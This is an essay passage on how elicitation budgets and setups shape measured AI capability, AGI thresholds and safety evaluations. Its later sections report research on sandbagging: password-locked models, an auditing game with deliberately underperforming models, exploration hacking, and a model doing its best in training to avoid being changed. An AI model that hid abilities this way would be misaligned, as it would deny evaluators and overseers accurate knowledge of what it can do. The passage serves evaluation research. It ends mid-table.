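Greenblatt raised a further problem with METR's chart, and Ord accepted it. METR estimated the results for small budgets by cutting long runs short, but an agent given a small budget from the start might work differently, for example by checking less and answering sooner. If so, the curve is too low for small budgets and looks steeper than it should. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves in a similar way, by recording when each long run first succeeded. UK AISI's two-hour horizon also comes from success rates cut off at 2.5 million tokens, so *C* at that budget may be higher than two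 hours suggests. To find out, testers would have to tell the model its limit and look for the best setup within it.

The kind of spending that produced the gain does not affect the value of *C*, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether using a model at its maximum will be worth the money.

### What a plateau establishes

METR's review describes a common way to avoid choosing a token budget, which is to keep adding tokens until the score stops rising, then report that score. This works only if the score levels off.

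When the score stops rising, the testers have learned that more tokens did not help one model on one set of tasks in one setup, up to the largest budget they tried. The model could still score higher in a different setup. If the model that scored 57 out of 100 had stopped improving long before it ran out of tokens, its testers would do better to spend the rest of their money on fine-tuning or a different scaffold.

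McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as levelled off if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On a pass-or-fail benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs at each, one success during that doubling adds 0.2 points, or about 0.7 points per tenfold increase, so it takes two successes to exceed the threshold. FrontierMath's 12 problems give only 60 runs, so a single success during the last doubling is equivalent to 5.5 points per tenfold increase and can determine whether a model counts as levelled off.

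The rules of a test can also produce a plateau. On HealthBench, the check for repeated answers ended at least 99.5 per cent of runs, almost always before they had used up their 10 million tokens. This shows that the models soon started repeating themselves, but it is weak evidence about what they could have done with all 10 million tokens if the scaffold had pushed them to try something new. In METR's chart, some models' curves ran flat and then jumped at the end because those models did not give an answer until the last moment. Ord reasoned from the jump that they must have been making progress all along.

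Two models' scores on The Last Ones levelled off as they used more tokens, apparently for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early in the attack, while the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of it. A better setup would therefore have much more room to raise Sonnet 4.5's score than Mythos Preview's.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for plateaus. It plots the scores of many models against the tokens they used. Among models released in each half-year, the average score of the ten best levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens, though that number generally grew over time. Extra inference compute could partly make up for less training. To reach 70 per cent on a set of hard science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 14 times as many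 tokens (1.6 million instead of about 111,000).

However, most of these comparisons are between different models. If the models that used the most tokens were worse in some other way, the average would flatten even if each model still improved with more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla also tested two OpenAI models with public weights at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and their scores usually rose with the number of tokens. This is closer to measuring *C*, but it covers only three settings.

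Nobody yet knows on which tasks scores really plateau. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher joelbkr says the limits are unclear to METR too. Extra tokens seem to help with large software projects that can be divided into parts, and with machine learning experiments in which a model can try many options that each take few resources to test. UK AISI likewise expects the largest gains where a model can check its own work.

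### When the ceiling costs too much to measure

In his 2026 ICML talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that single scores hide how much performance now depends on inference compute. Longer reasoning, scaffolds and teams of models all raise scores as spending grows. Brown wants evaluators to publish curves of performance against compute, and wants companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic uses that involve a lot of compute. If the curve for a dangerous ability keeps rising, its ceiling may be too expensive for anyone to measure.

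At present budgets, testing costs are modest. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an average run on UK AISI's hacking tasks cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. With a limit 100 times as high, the total could reach $355,000, though it would be lower if many runs succeeded early. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, each further gain costs about twice as much as the one before. In an Epoch AI test that involved rebuilding existing programs from scratch, one model has already used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not.

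Evaluators can try to extrapolate from runs that use less compute, as UK AISI is learning to do, but the plateaus show that this could be unreliable. A curve may flatten just beyond the last measured point, or a model may solve its first hard task there.

Waiting for prices to fall is also risky. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 9- to 900-fold each year. Even at the slowest rate, performance that costs $355,000 to elicit today would cost about $4,400 in two years, and many more people could afford it. Part of that fall comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing, so the price of running any one model falls more slowly. But as long as that price falls, a fixed dollar budget buys more tokens each year, and *C* for that budget can rise even if the weights and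 techniques stay the same.

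## Whether an AGI threshold depends on the elicitation budget

People often talk about AGI as a line that some model will cross on a particular day. If capability depends on how much someone spends on elicitation, the day may depend on it too. The argument goes like this:

1. AGI is a level of capability, so a model is AGI if its capability on some broad set of tasks reaches a threshold.
2. Capability is the best score that anyone could get from the model within a budget.
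3. That score rises with the budget.
4. Therefore, whether a model is AGI depends on the budget, and so does the date of the first AGI.

A score that rises with the budget may never reach the threshold, or may start above it, so the rise alone doesn't show that the budget determines whether a model meets the threshold. Let *b*\* be the smallest budget at which *C*(*M*, *T*, *b*) reaches the threshold. Two people who assume different budgets will disagree about whether the model meets the threshold only if *b*\* is above the smaller budget and no higher than the larger one. If *b*\* is one cent, or if no budget is enough, they don't need to agree on a budget.

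### What people mean by AGI

Some definitions of AGI are about what a system can do, and others are about how useful it is to an employer. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. The six principles behind these grades, as listed by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, include "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes" and "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". A system can therefore qualify once someone shows that it can do the tasks, even if no business uses it. None of the six principles limits what the demonstration may cost, or which prompts and tools it may involve. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google, builds on this work with a list of the mental abilities that an AGI "should be able to match".

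*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the level of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and reading, and a total score of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they do not offer the score as a forecast of automation. Anyone may do the testing, using the best tests available at the time.

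The AGI definition sets no limit on cost, but speed is one of its ten abilities, so a setup that takes an hour to answer each question would lose marks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, criticises it for not stating "whether prompted performance is meant to suffice". The score for GPT-5 comes from its "Auto" mode, in which the software sets how long the model reasons, and a determined tester could probably get a higher score.

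The rules on tools could also change the score. Both models got zero out of ten for storing new long-term memories. A scaffold that saves notes to a file and reads them back next week might earn some of those marks. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying abilities, and they are wary of tasks that a system can solve through "compensatory strategies", which may include saving notes to a file. Two testers with almost the same elicitation budget could therefore get different scores from the same model if only one of them allowed the file.

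OpenAI's charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "autonomous" limits how much human help a setup may include. The charter sets no price limit, but an employer will not pay $1,000 for work that a person does equally well for $100. If being economically useful means being worth hiring, wages limit the elicitation budget, and a model could become AGI because computing got cheaper, with no change to its weights. Scores on reasoning tests are weak evidence of whether a model meets this definition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on one such test in September 2026, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no result for it on GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from paid work.

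### One setup for every task

If the definition of capability left out the budget, far too many models would pass, because almost any large model could learn almost any narrow skill with unlimited training. Another option is to apply the AGI label to a whole system, meaning the model together with its scaffold. Each setup is then a separate system with its own score, so one can decide whether a given system is AGI without searching for the best setup. The budget still affects when the first AGI appears, since finding and building the system takes resources.

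The word "general" causes a further difficulty. Suppose that fine-tuning a model on programming gives it 90 per cent on programming and 50 per cent on medicine, while fine-tuning it on medicine gives the opposite result. A tester who looks for the best score on each subject will report 90 per cent on both. But neither version reaches 80 per cent on both, so if the threshold is 80 per cent on every subject, there is no single setup that passes. In general, for setups *e* and subjects *f*,

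max over *e* of (min over *f* of *S*) ≤ min over *f* of (max over *e* of *S*)

The left side is the best all-round setup's score on its weakest subject. On the right side, the tester can use a different setup for each subject. Software that sends each question to whichever version of the model handles that subject better would make the two sides equal, provided that the budget covers both versions.

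*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a definition of the stricter kind. It rates an agent, with its setup already in place, on several families of tasks, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. The agent's rating in each family is its worst score on any of several groups of tests "under fixed resources". To reach a given level, the agent must pass a threshold in every family. Under such a rule, the hardest family determines *b*\*. If a model's memory score levels off below the threshold, no increase in the elicitation budget for mathematics will make it AGI.

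### Two models that change places

Suppose model A can solve 60 per cent of tasks at a cost of $1 each and 65 per cent at $1,000 each. Model B can solve 40 per cent at $1 and 85 per cent at $1,000. If both scores rise evenly with the logarithm of the cost *c* per task, then

A(*c*) = 60 + (5/3) log₁₀ *c*

B(*c*) = 40 + 15 log₁₀ *c*

| Cost per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
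| $10 | 61.7% | 55.0% |
| $32 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| $100 | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| $464 | 64.4% | 80.0% |
| $1,000 | 65.0% | 85.0% |

A is the better model below about $32 a task, and B is better above that. If the threshold for AGI is 80 per cent, B reaches it at about $464 a task.

A fails at any price that anyone would pay, because if its trend continued, it would reach 80 per cent only at a trillion dollars a task. With a threshold of 30 per cent, both models would pass for a dollar. Testers therefore have to find out for each model and threshold whether the verdict depends on the budget. In UK AISI's tests of real models, scores kept rising with more tokens on hacking tasks but barely moved on medical conversations.

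For a model like B, people who assume different budgets per task would also disagree about when AGI arrives. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, newer models would match B's $464 performance for $1 in about 2.4 years (ln 464 / ln 13). Somebody willing to pay $1,000 a task would say that AGI is already here, while somebody with a $1 budget in mind would expect it in 2.4 years, though the two might agree about every measurement. With Cottier's wider range of 9- to 900-fold a year, the wait would be between 11 months and 2.8 years.

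The price at which B crosses the threshold is also hard to measure precisely. If B's true success rate is 80 per cent, its measured rate on a test of 100 tasks has a standard error of four percentage points. On B's curve, 76 per cent corresponds to about $250 a task and 84 per cent to about $860.

Something like this has happened on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed the best commercial model at 37.6 per cent for $2.20 a task, and a more elaborate system that the company Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 54 per cent for $30 a task. That year's winner of the foundation's public contest, which strictly limits computing, scored 24 per cent. The contest's grand prize requires 85 per cent. The foundation's results table lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2 per cent, dated 9 June 2026. According to *ARC Prize 2026*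 (Faisal, 2026), the first contest entries to pass 85 per cent appear in the results of 4 December, about six months later. The comparison is rough because the contest uses its own hidden puzzles.

### The same model at 70 and at 100 per cent

ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's next benchmark, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

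In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent, using the adapter. With the standard setup, it scored 70.3 per cent. The gap was different for other companies' models:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard scores are from Faisal. The 97.7 per cent for Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's results table, which does not name the setup, though it is presumably the adapted one. Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup and Astra in the adapted one. With a threshold of 80 per cent, only Fable 5.2 passes in both. With a threshold of 48 per cent, OpenAI's estimate of the average human tester's score, all three models pass in both.

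The two columns can't be read as a small budget and a large one, because an earlier model cost less to run with the adapter than without it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for that model, the September version of GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. The model scored higher and cost less with the adapter at every level. At maximum effort, it scored 98.6 per cent for $17,332 with the adapter and 62.7 per cent for $26,098 without it. Any running budget that covers the standard setup also covers the one with the adapter, so 62.7 per cent isn't the true maximum for any running budget, unless the tester has a reason other than cost to forbid the adapter.

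ARC Prize uses the standard setup because it wants to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them, deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI defends the adapter by arguing that its models learned in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, which the standard setup discards after every move. The comparison with people supports OpenAI's argument, since a human player remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. But a setup that one company designed for its own product is a poor basis for judging whether its model is better than another company's.

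OpenAI announced Astra with the adapter's best score, 99.9 per cent, and declared the start of the AGI era. A good part of that score must be due to the model, because OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games with the same two features switched on. The Next Web's objection in the title *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far ("harness" is another word for a scaffold).

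A better objection is that the games cover too little. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and most real problems do not. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that success on the benchmark does not prove AGI, and expects many failures on open-ended tasks. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, would also require good scores for memory, hearing and many other abilities. If these critics are right, a bigger budget for playing ARC-AGI-3 would not settle whether Astra is AGI.

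### Finding out later that a model had passed

GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 7.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

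That was a large improvement, but 38 per cent is still below most thresholds anyone would propose. The difference was larger for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's table lists it at 30.16 per cent, dated 24 July 2026. Strands Agents, an open-source project that makes software for agents, later ran Opus 5 in its own scaffold and got 99.95 per cent. The two figures are comparable only if they come from similar games, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores suggest that the public games are easier. If they are comparable, Opus 5 was already able to pass a threshold of 80 per cent in July, when its official score was about 30 per cent.

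Whether the model had "already passed" depends on what the budget has to cover. Suppose a scaffold takes $200,000 of programmers' time to invent, and the budget for finding and running a setup is $50,000. At release, the scaffold is over budget, so the model is below the threshold. The model crosses the threshold when somebody publishes the scaffold, because anyone can then download it for free. But if the budget covers only the cost of running the model, the model was above the threshold from the start, and people just didn't know it until the scaffold was published. The distinction hardly matters for OpenAI's two settings. ChatGPT already used them, so finding them would have cost very little, and the first testers had under-elicited the model.

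A test score is only a lower bound on capability, so it is easier to establish that a model is AGI than that it is not. This makes it awkward to attach legal duties to the label. A regulator could date the duties from the first demonstration that the model is AGI, which would be fair to a developer who could not have known earlier but would not undo any harm done in the meantime.

### People also need training, time and tools

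Human ability depends on resources too, which makes it less strange that a model could be AGI for people with $1,000 to spend but not for people with $1. The well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition has had years of schooling. An accountant is much better with a spreadsheet than without one, and most students would do better in an exam if they had a week. People still treat whether a student can do calculus as a matter of fact, and they either state the conditions or take them for granted.

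The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 also depends on elicitation. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public in 90-minute sessions, without a scratch pad or a way to run code. It says that humans can solve every game, whereas OpenAI puts the average tester's score at 48 per cent. Both can be true because wasted moves lower the score, and a game counts as solvable if some people solve it, even if others fail. "Human level" on this benchmark could therefore mean a score near 48 per cent if it refers to a typical person, or near 100 per cent if it refers to the best of several people, which is a kind of elicitation.

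Spending can vary far more for models than for people, though. A tester can raise a model's spending from $1 to $1,000 by changing a setting, while a person given a thousand times as long for a one-hour task would work for about half a year. Tests of AI also have hardly any generally accepted conditions, unlike exams and driving tests.

People also choose most of their own tools, whereas a model usually gets a scaffold that somebody else built, though this is changing. In a third setup, Astra could run code and wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had nothing similar. But when a model builds its own scaffold, the work of building it is included in the inference compute,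 which is much easier to price than a programmer's ingenuity.

### Ways to fix the budget

One way to set the elicitation budget is to name an actor and use that actor's means. Google DeepMind's standard of a motivated bad actor works this way, and it suits misuse thresholds, which concern particular kinds of people. AGI has no obvious actor, and the date it is reached could differ depending on whether the budget is a subscriber's, a large company's or a government's.

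Another option is to set the budget at what a human would cost for the same work, which is the natural choice for an economic definition. Suppose a software engineer costs $120 an hour, as in Ord's comparison. If the tasks in the example take an hour each, the budget is $120 and model B scores 71 per cent, which is too low. If they take four hours each, the budget is $480 and B just passes.

One-off elicitation costs can make the result depend on how many tasks the model does. If B also needs $100,000 of fine-tuning to reach its scores, the developer has to spread that sum over the tasks. With a limit of $480 a task and a running cost of $464, only about $16 a task is left for fine-tuning, so B passes only if it does at least about 6,300 tasks. A model could then count as AGI for a common kind of work but not for a rare one.

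The human cost can also be disputed. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated the cost of the energy a player's brain uses, which is 0.067 cents a game, about 19,000 times less. Even at the higher figure, the $18,817 spent on Astra's best run would have paid for more than 1,400 human attempts. However, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". By that standard, Astra matches people on these games if efficiency is measured in actions, but probably not if it is measured in money.

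Testers could also raise the budget until the score stops rising, and use the plateau. This is attractive for a definition based on potential, because no one has to choose a budget. It roughly works for model A, but model B is still improving at $1,000. The test setup can also cause a plateau. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the last two increases in reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 54.8 to 59.3 and then to 62.7 per cent. A tester who saw the gains shrinking might have guessed at a ceiling in the sixties, even though the model was already scoring 98 per cent or more with the adapter.

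Finally, everyone could use a standard setup. Scores would be comparable across models and years, and a new scaffold would not change old verdicts. But the scores would no longer measure capability in the evaluators' sense, because the standard setup may suit some models badly, as it did GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results for both of its setups. For AGI claims, a published curve of score against cost would be even more useful, since readers could find *b*\* for their preferred threshold.

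### Thresholds based on the speed of research

Some safety thresholds avoid the choice of budget by looking at what models achieve in use. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic reaches it when the company observes its models' overall capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from extra computing or other inputs. This is a threshold for very powerful AI rather than a definition of AGI, and it reverses Morris and colleagues' principle because unused potential does not count.

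The budget here is whatever Anthropic spends on research. The company has good reason to get the best work it can from its models, but the result still depends on its resources. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the rate at which methods improve is proportional to √(labour × computing for experiments). To triple that rate with the same computing, AI would have to multiply the researchers' labour by nine. By the same formula, a company with a quarter of the computing would improve its methods half as fast with the same models.

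METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on an internal Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks, so under-eliciting the newest models would lower their scores and, in turn, the estimate.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

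The range is so wide that it is hard to tell whether the true figure is above or below two. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report called it plausible that the company had exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A threshold based on research speed can therefore also turn out to have been crossed months earlier, even if nobody has invented a better scaffold.

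A company that counts expected speed as well as observed speed can act before the measurements are clear. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met it. An expectation of faster progress depends less than a measurement on how well anyone has elicited the current models, but it could be too high or too low, and outsiders have little to check it against.

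## Tasks that nobody can demonstrate

Testers can use a budget of any size well only if they can tell a better performance from a worse one. It helps even more if they can produce a good performance themselves. They can do both for short programming problems like those in HumanEval. For an unsolved problem in mathematics, they can't write down a solution, but a computer can check a proof. Nobody can show the model the best plan for keeping a company ahead of its rivals for ten years, or tell today whether the model has found it.

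What a low score shows about a model's capability depends on whether testers have good demonstrations of the task or a way to check the model's answers. If they have demonstrations, they can train the model on them, and continued failure is fairly strong evidence that it can't do the task. If they can only check answers, they can train the model by rewarding its successes, but this doesn't work if it never succeeds. If they have neither, they may not know whether the model has done well.

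### Models with a password

To test how well elicitation works, researchers need a model with an ability that they can verify but that it doesn't normally show. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to imitate a much weaker model unless they were given a password, and called these models password-locked. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by training the models without the password, and used the score with the password as the ceiling.

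Most of the locked models had about seven billion weights. The tasks were 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 code critiques (explaining what is wrong with a faulty program) and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

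The demonstrations did not have to cover every kind of problem. When the researchers trained on one subject or difficulty level, performance usually recovered on the others too, even if each had its own password. The researchers suggest that "give the right answer" may be a more prominent concept inside the model than "give the right answer in biology".

Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When the researchers trained the locked model on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, it ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below the best performance it was capable of, no matter how many answers it trained on. Real safety tests could have the same problem. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions from such tests.

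Even a good demonstration may be hard for a particular model to imitate. On the code critiques, training on reference answers left the score well below the ceiling. Training on answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate brought the score very close to the ceiling on every task. Testers of a real model would not have such answers, because they would have to elicit the ability first to get them.

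These locks may also be easier to remove than anything that arises naturally, since the researchers added them by fine-tuning. In a toy experiment with very small models, removing a lock that had been present from the start of training was still possible but took two to four times as much data.

### One correct example per test

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested elicitation on models that one team of researchers had prepared to mislead another. In the final round, the first team supplied five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test, and the second team had to identify those two.

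The most effective technique was to fine-tune the suspect model many times on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task from the test. This fully restored the performance of both underperforming models. One of them, Cedar, underperformed on many tests, and after the training it always scored higher than it did with its password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking tasks. The second team ran out of time to train on those tasks, so the researchers confirmed only afterwards that training on one demonstration would have worked on Oak.

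That demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, although the password raised it by only 13. The score with the password was therefore not Oak's true maximum. The other 22 points must have come from correcting ordinary under-elicitation or from teaching the model something new.

Some honest models also improved. One gained ten points on graduate-level science questions, and another gained ten on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly 100 per cent at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. A large gain was therefore weak evidence that a model had been holding back, and the second team judged only two of the five models correctly. An evaluator who only wants the highest score doesn't need to know whether a model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that,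 for now, developers train models on the test task to remove any underperformance, since detecting it is harder.

Training on a different task had mixed results. A single demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking tasks and 41 points at noughts and crosses. Demonstrations from other tests made almost no difference to Oak's hacking score. Training the models not to refuse requests helped neither. Oak is a real case of the problem in Clymer's collusion example. This is bad news for anyone testing an ability that nobody can demonstrate, because they can train the model only on demonstrations of similar tasks.

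### When imitation holds a model back

In his Redwood Research essay, Clymer sets out two conditions that training must meet to reveal what a model can do:

- The training must penalise underperformance, so that the model gets a worse result whenever it does less well than it could.
- The training must then actually remove the underperformance.

Training on demonstrations rewards a model for resembling the demonstrator, not directly for doing well. Suppose a model scores 40 on a task, the best human method scores 70, and the model has a different method that would score 90. Training on the human method will penalise the better method along with the worse ones. The model's score will rise from 40 to 70, and the testers may conclude that 70 is the best it can do.

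Models already work differently from people in some ways. Clymer notes that on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts would check its score less often, and might do worse.

People can partly make up for this by taking more time, such as a week to prepare or judge something that a model produces in five minutes. Clymer therefore thinks the problem may become serious only when models are far better than people. But a model could reach that level early in some narrow skill, such as recognising the author of an anonymous account from the writing style, which a hurried human tester would probably miss.

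Clymer is fairly optimistic about the second condition because "do not hold back" is a simple rule, much like "do not refuse", and a model should be able to learn it from a few examples. The experiments with passwords support this. But if a model holds back on one task in a thousand, fixing that raises its average score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training does little to correct it. Training may also fail to elicit an ability that it did not directly produce. For example, a model that learned to pick up new skills over a few days might also be able to do so over a month, even though nobody could train it on tasks that long.

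A model could also do its best during training so that the training would not change it, and continue to underperform elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it with their own models, which had learned when to underperform but did not reason about it.

### When only a checker exists

When testers have no good demonstrations, they can let the model make many attempts and train it on the ones that pass a check. In one method that Greenblatt and colleagues tried, a locked model attempted 640 problems. The researchers kept the best 64 attempts, breaking ties at random, and trained the model on them. They did this 50 times.

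If the model starts with a success rate of 1 per cent, about six of the 640 attempts will be right. All six will be among the 64 that the researchers keep, so about 10 per cent of the training examples will be correct. If the model then succeeds at that rate, the next round will produce about 64 right answers, and nearly all the training examples will be correct. But if the model starts with a success rate of one in 100,000, there is a 73 per cent chance that 50 rounds will not produce any right answers, in which case the model will have no correct examples to learn from.

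In the experiments, training by reward recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code critiques. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating one that almost never solved the problems. A model that began by writing random tokens did not improve at all. Adding some mediocre demonstrations often helped models reach a high score in fewer steps.

A model could hide an ability by never trying the approach that works. Evaluators call this exploration hacking. Clymer proposes telling the model which approach to try and checking that it does. This works only if a person can think of the approach, which is least likely on tasks where the model is better than people.

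So a low score is weaker evidence here than when good demonstrations exist, though a high score can be just as conclusive.

### The mathematics of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI published new results on ten problems in mathematics and related fields that had each been open for at least ten years. Nobody could have trained the model, an internal version of Astra, on a correct solution. But each result came with a certificate that a computer could check, according to a Forbes report quoted on Slashdot. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

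On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it came without a readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

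It took a day to establish that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that exact statement.
4. Several independently written checking programs accept the proof.

Only the first of these depended mainly on human judgement, and experts in number theory had already vetted the statement. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the independent programs checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. A person can know that the proof is right without understanding it or being able to produce one like it.

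This settles the question of ability, at least for a setup that included Alpöge. Torres, summarising a Quanta article, contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. An elicitation budget that covers the Riemann proof has to include those months. Alpöge may have contributed important ideas, but he could not have given Claude the answer the way a prompt with a dictionary does, because nobody knew it.

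Earlier failures had been weak evidence about what was possible. A commenter at Understanding AI recalled OpenAI's Noam Brown mentioning that the company had also tried problems it could not solve, including the Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof would soon have contradicted anyone who concluded that the hypothesis was beyond current AI. He used another company's model, so this is not an example of one model failing and later succeeding. But OpenAI's failure showed only that the setups it had tried did not find a proof with the effort it had spent, not that its model was incapable of finding one.

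Measuring *C* requires a record of failures as well as successes, because one success does not give a success rate. The same contributor guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the conjectures it tried, and noted that AI systems had solved three of the 50 open problems in a benchmark from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that research results of this kind "function as an existence proof", and that the benchmark is for the questions they leave open, such as the significance of the problems AI can solve.

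### Learning from a weaker teacher

When people cannot demonstrate excellent work, they can usually still demonstrate mediocre work. Researchers study whether that is enough by having a weak model teach a stronger one. They often report the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

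If the weak teacher scores 50 and the student could score 90 by learning from correct answers, the gap is 40 points. A student that reaches 80 with the weak teacher has recovered 30 of those points, or 75 per cent of the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to use AI to find better methods for this. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods on a small pair of Qwen models and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent. Their best method also recovered 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, neither of which had been used in the search. But the method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems.

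The copies of Claude also relied on correct answers to find the method. After each experiment, a server gave them the share of the gap they had recovered, which can't be calculated without those answers. This feedback would not be available on a task that nobody can check.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether the teacher's answer was right, using the teacher's internal activity at the end of the answer. They then trained the student only on the answers that the network scored as most likely to be right. The table gives three of their results, in per cent correct.

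| Student | Subject | Teacher | Student before training | After random teacher answers | After trusted teacher answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
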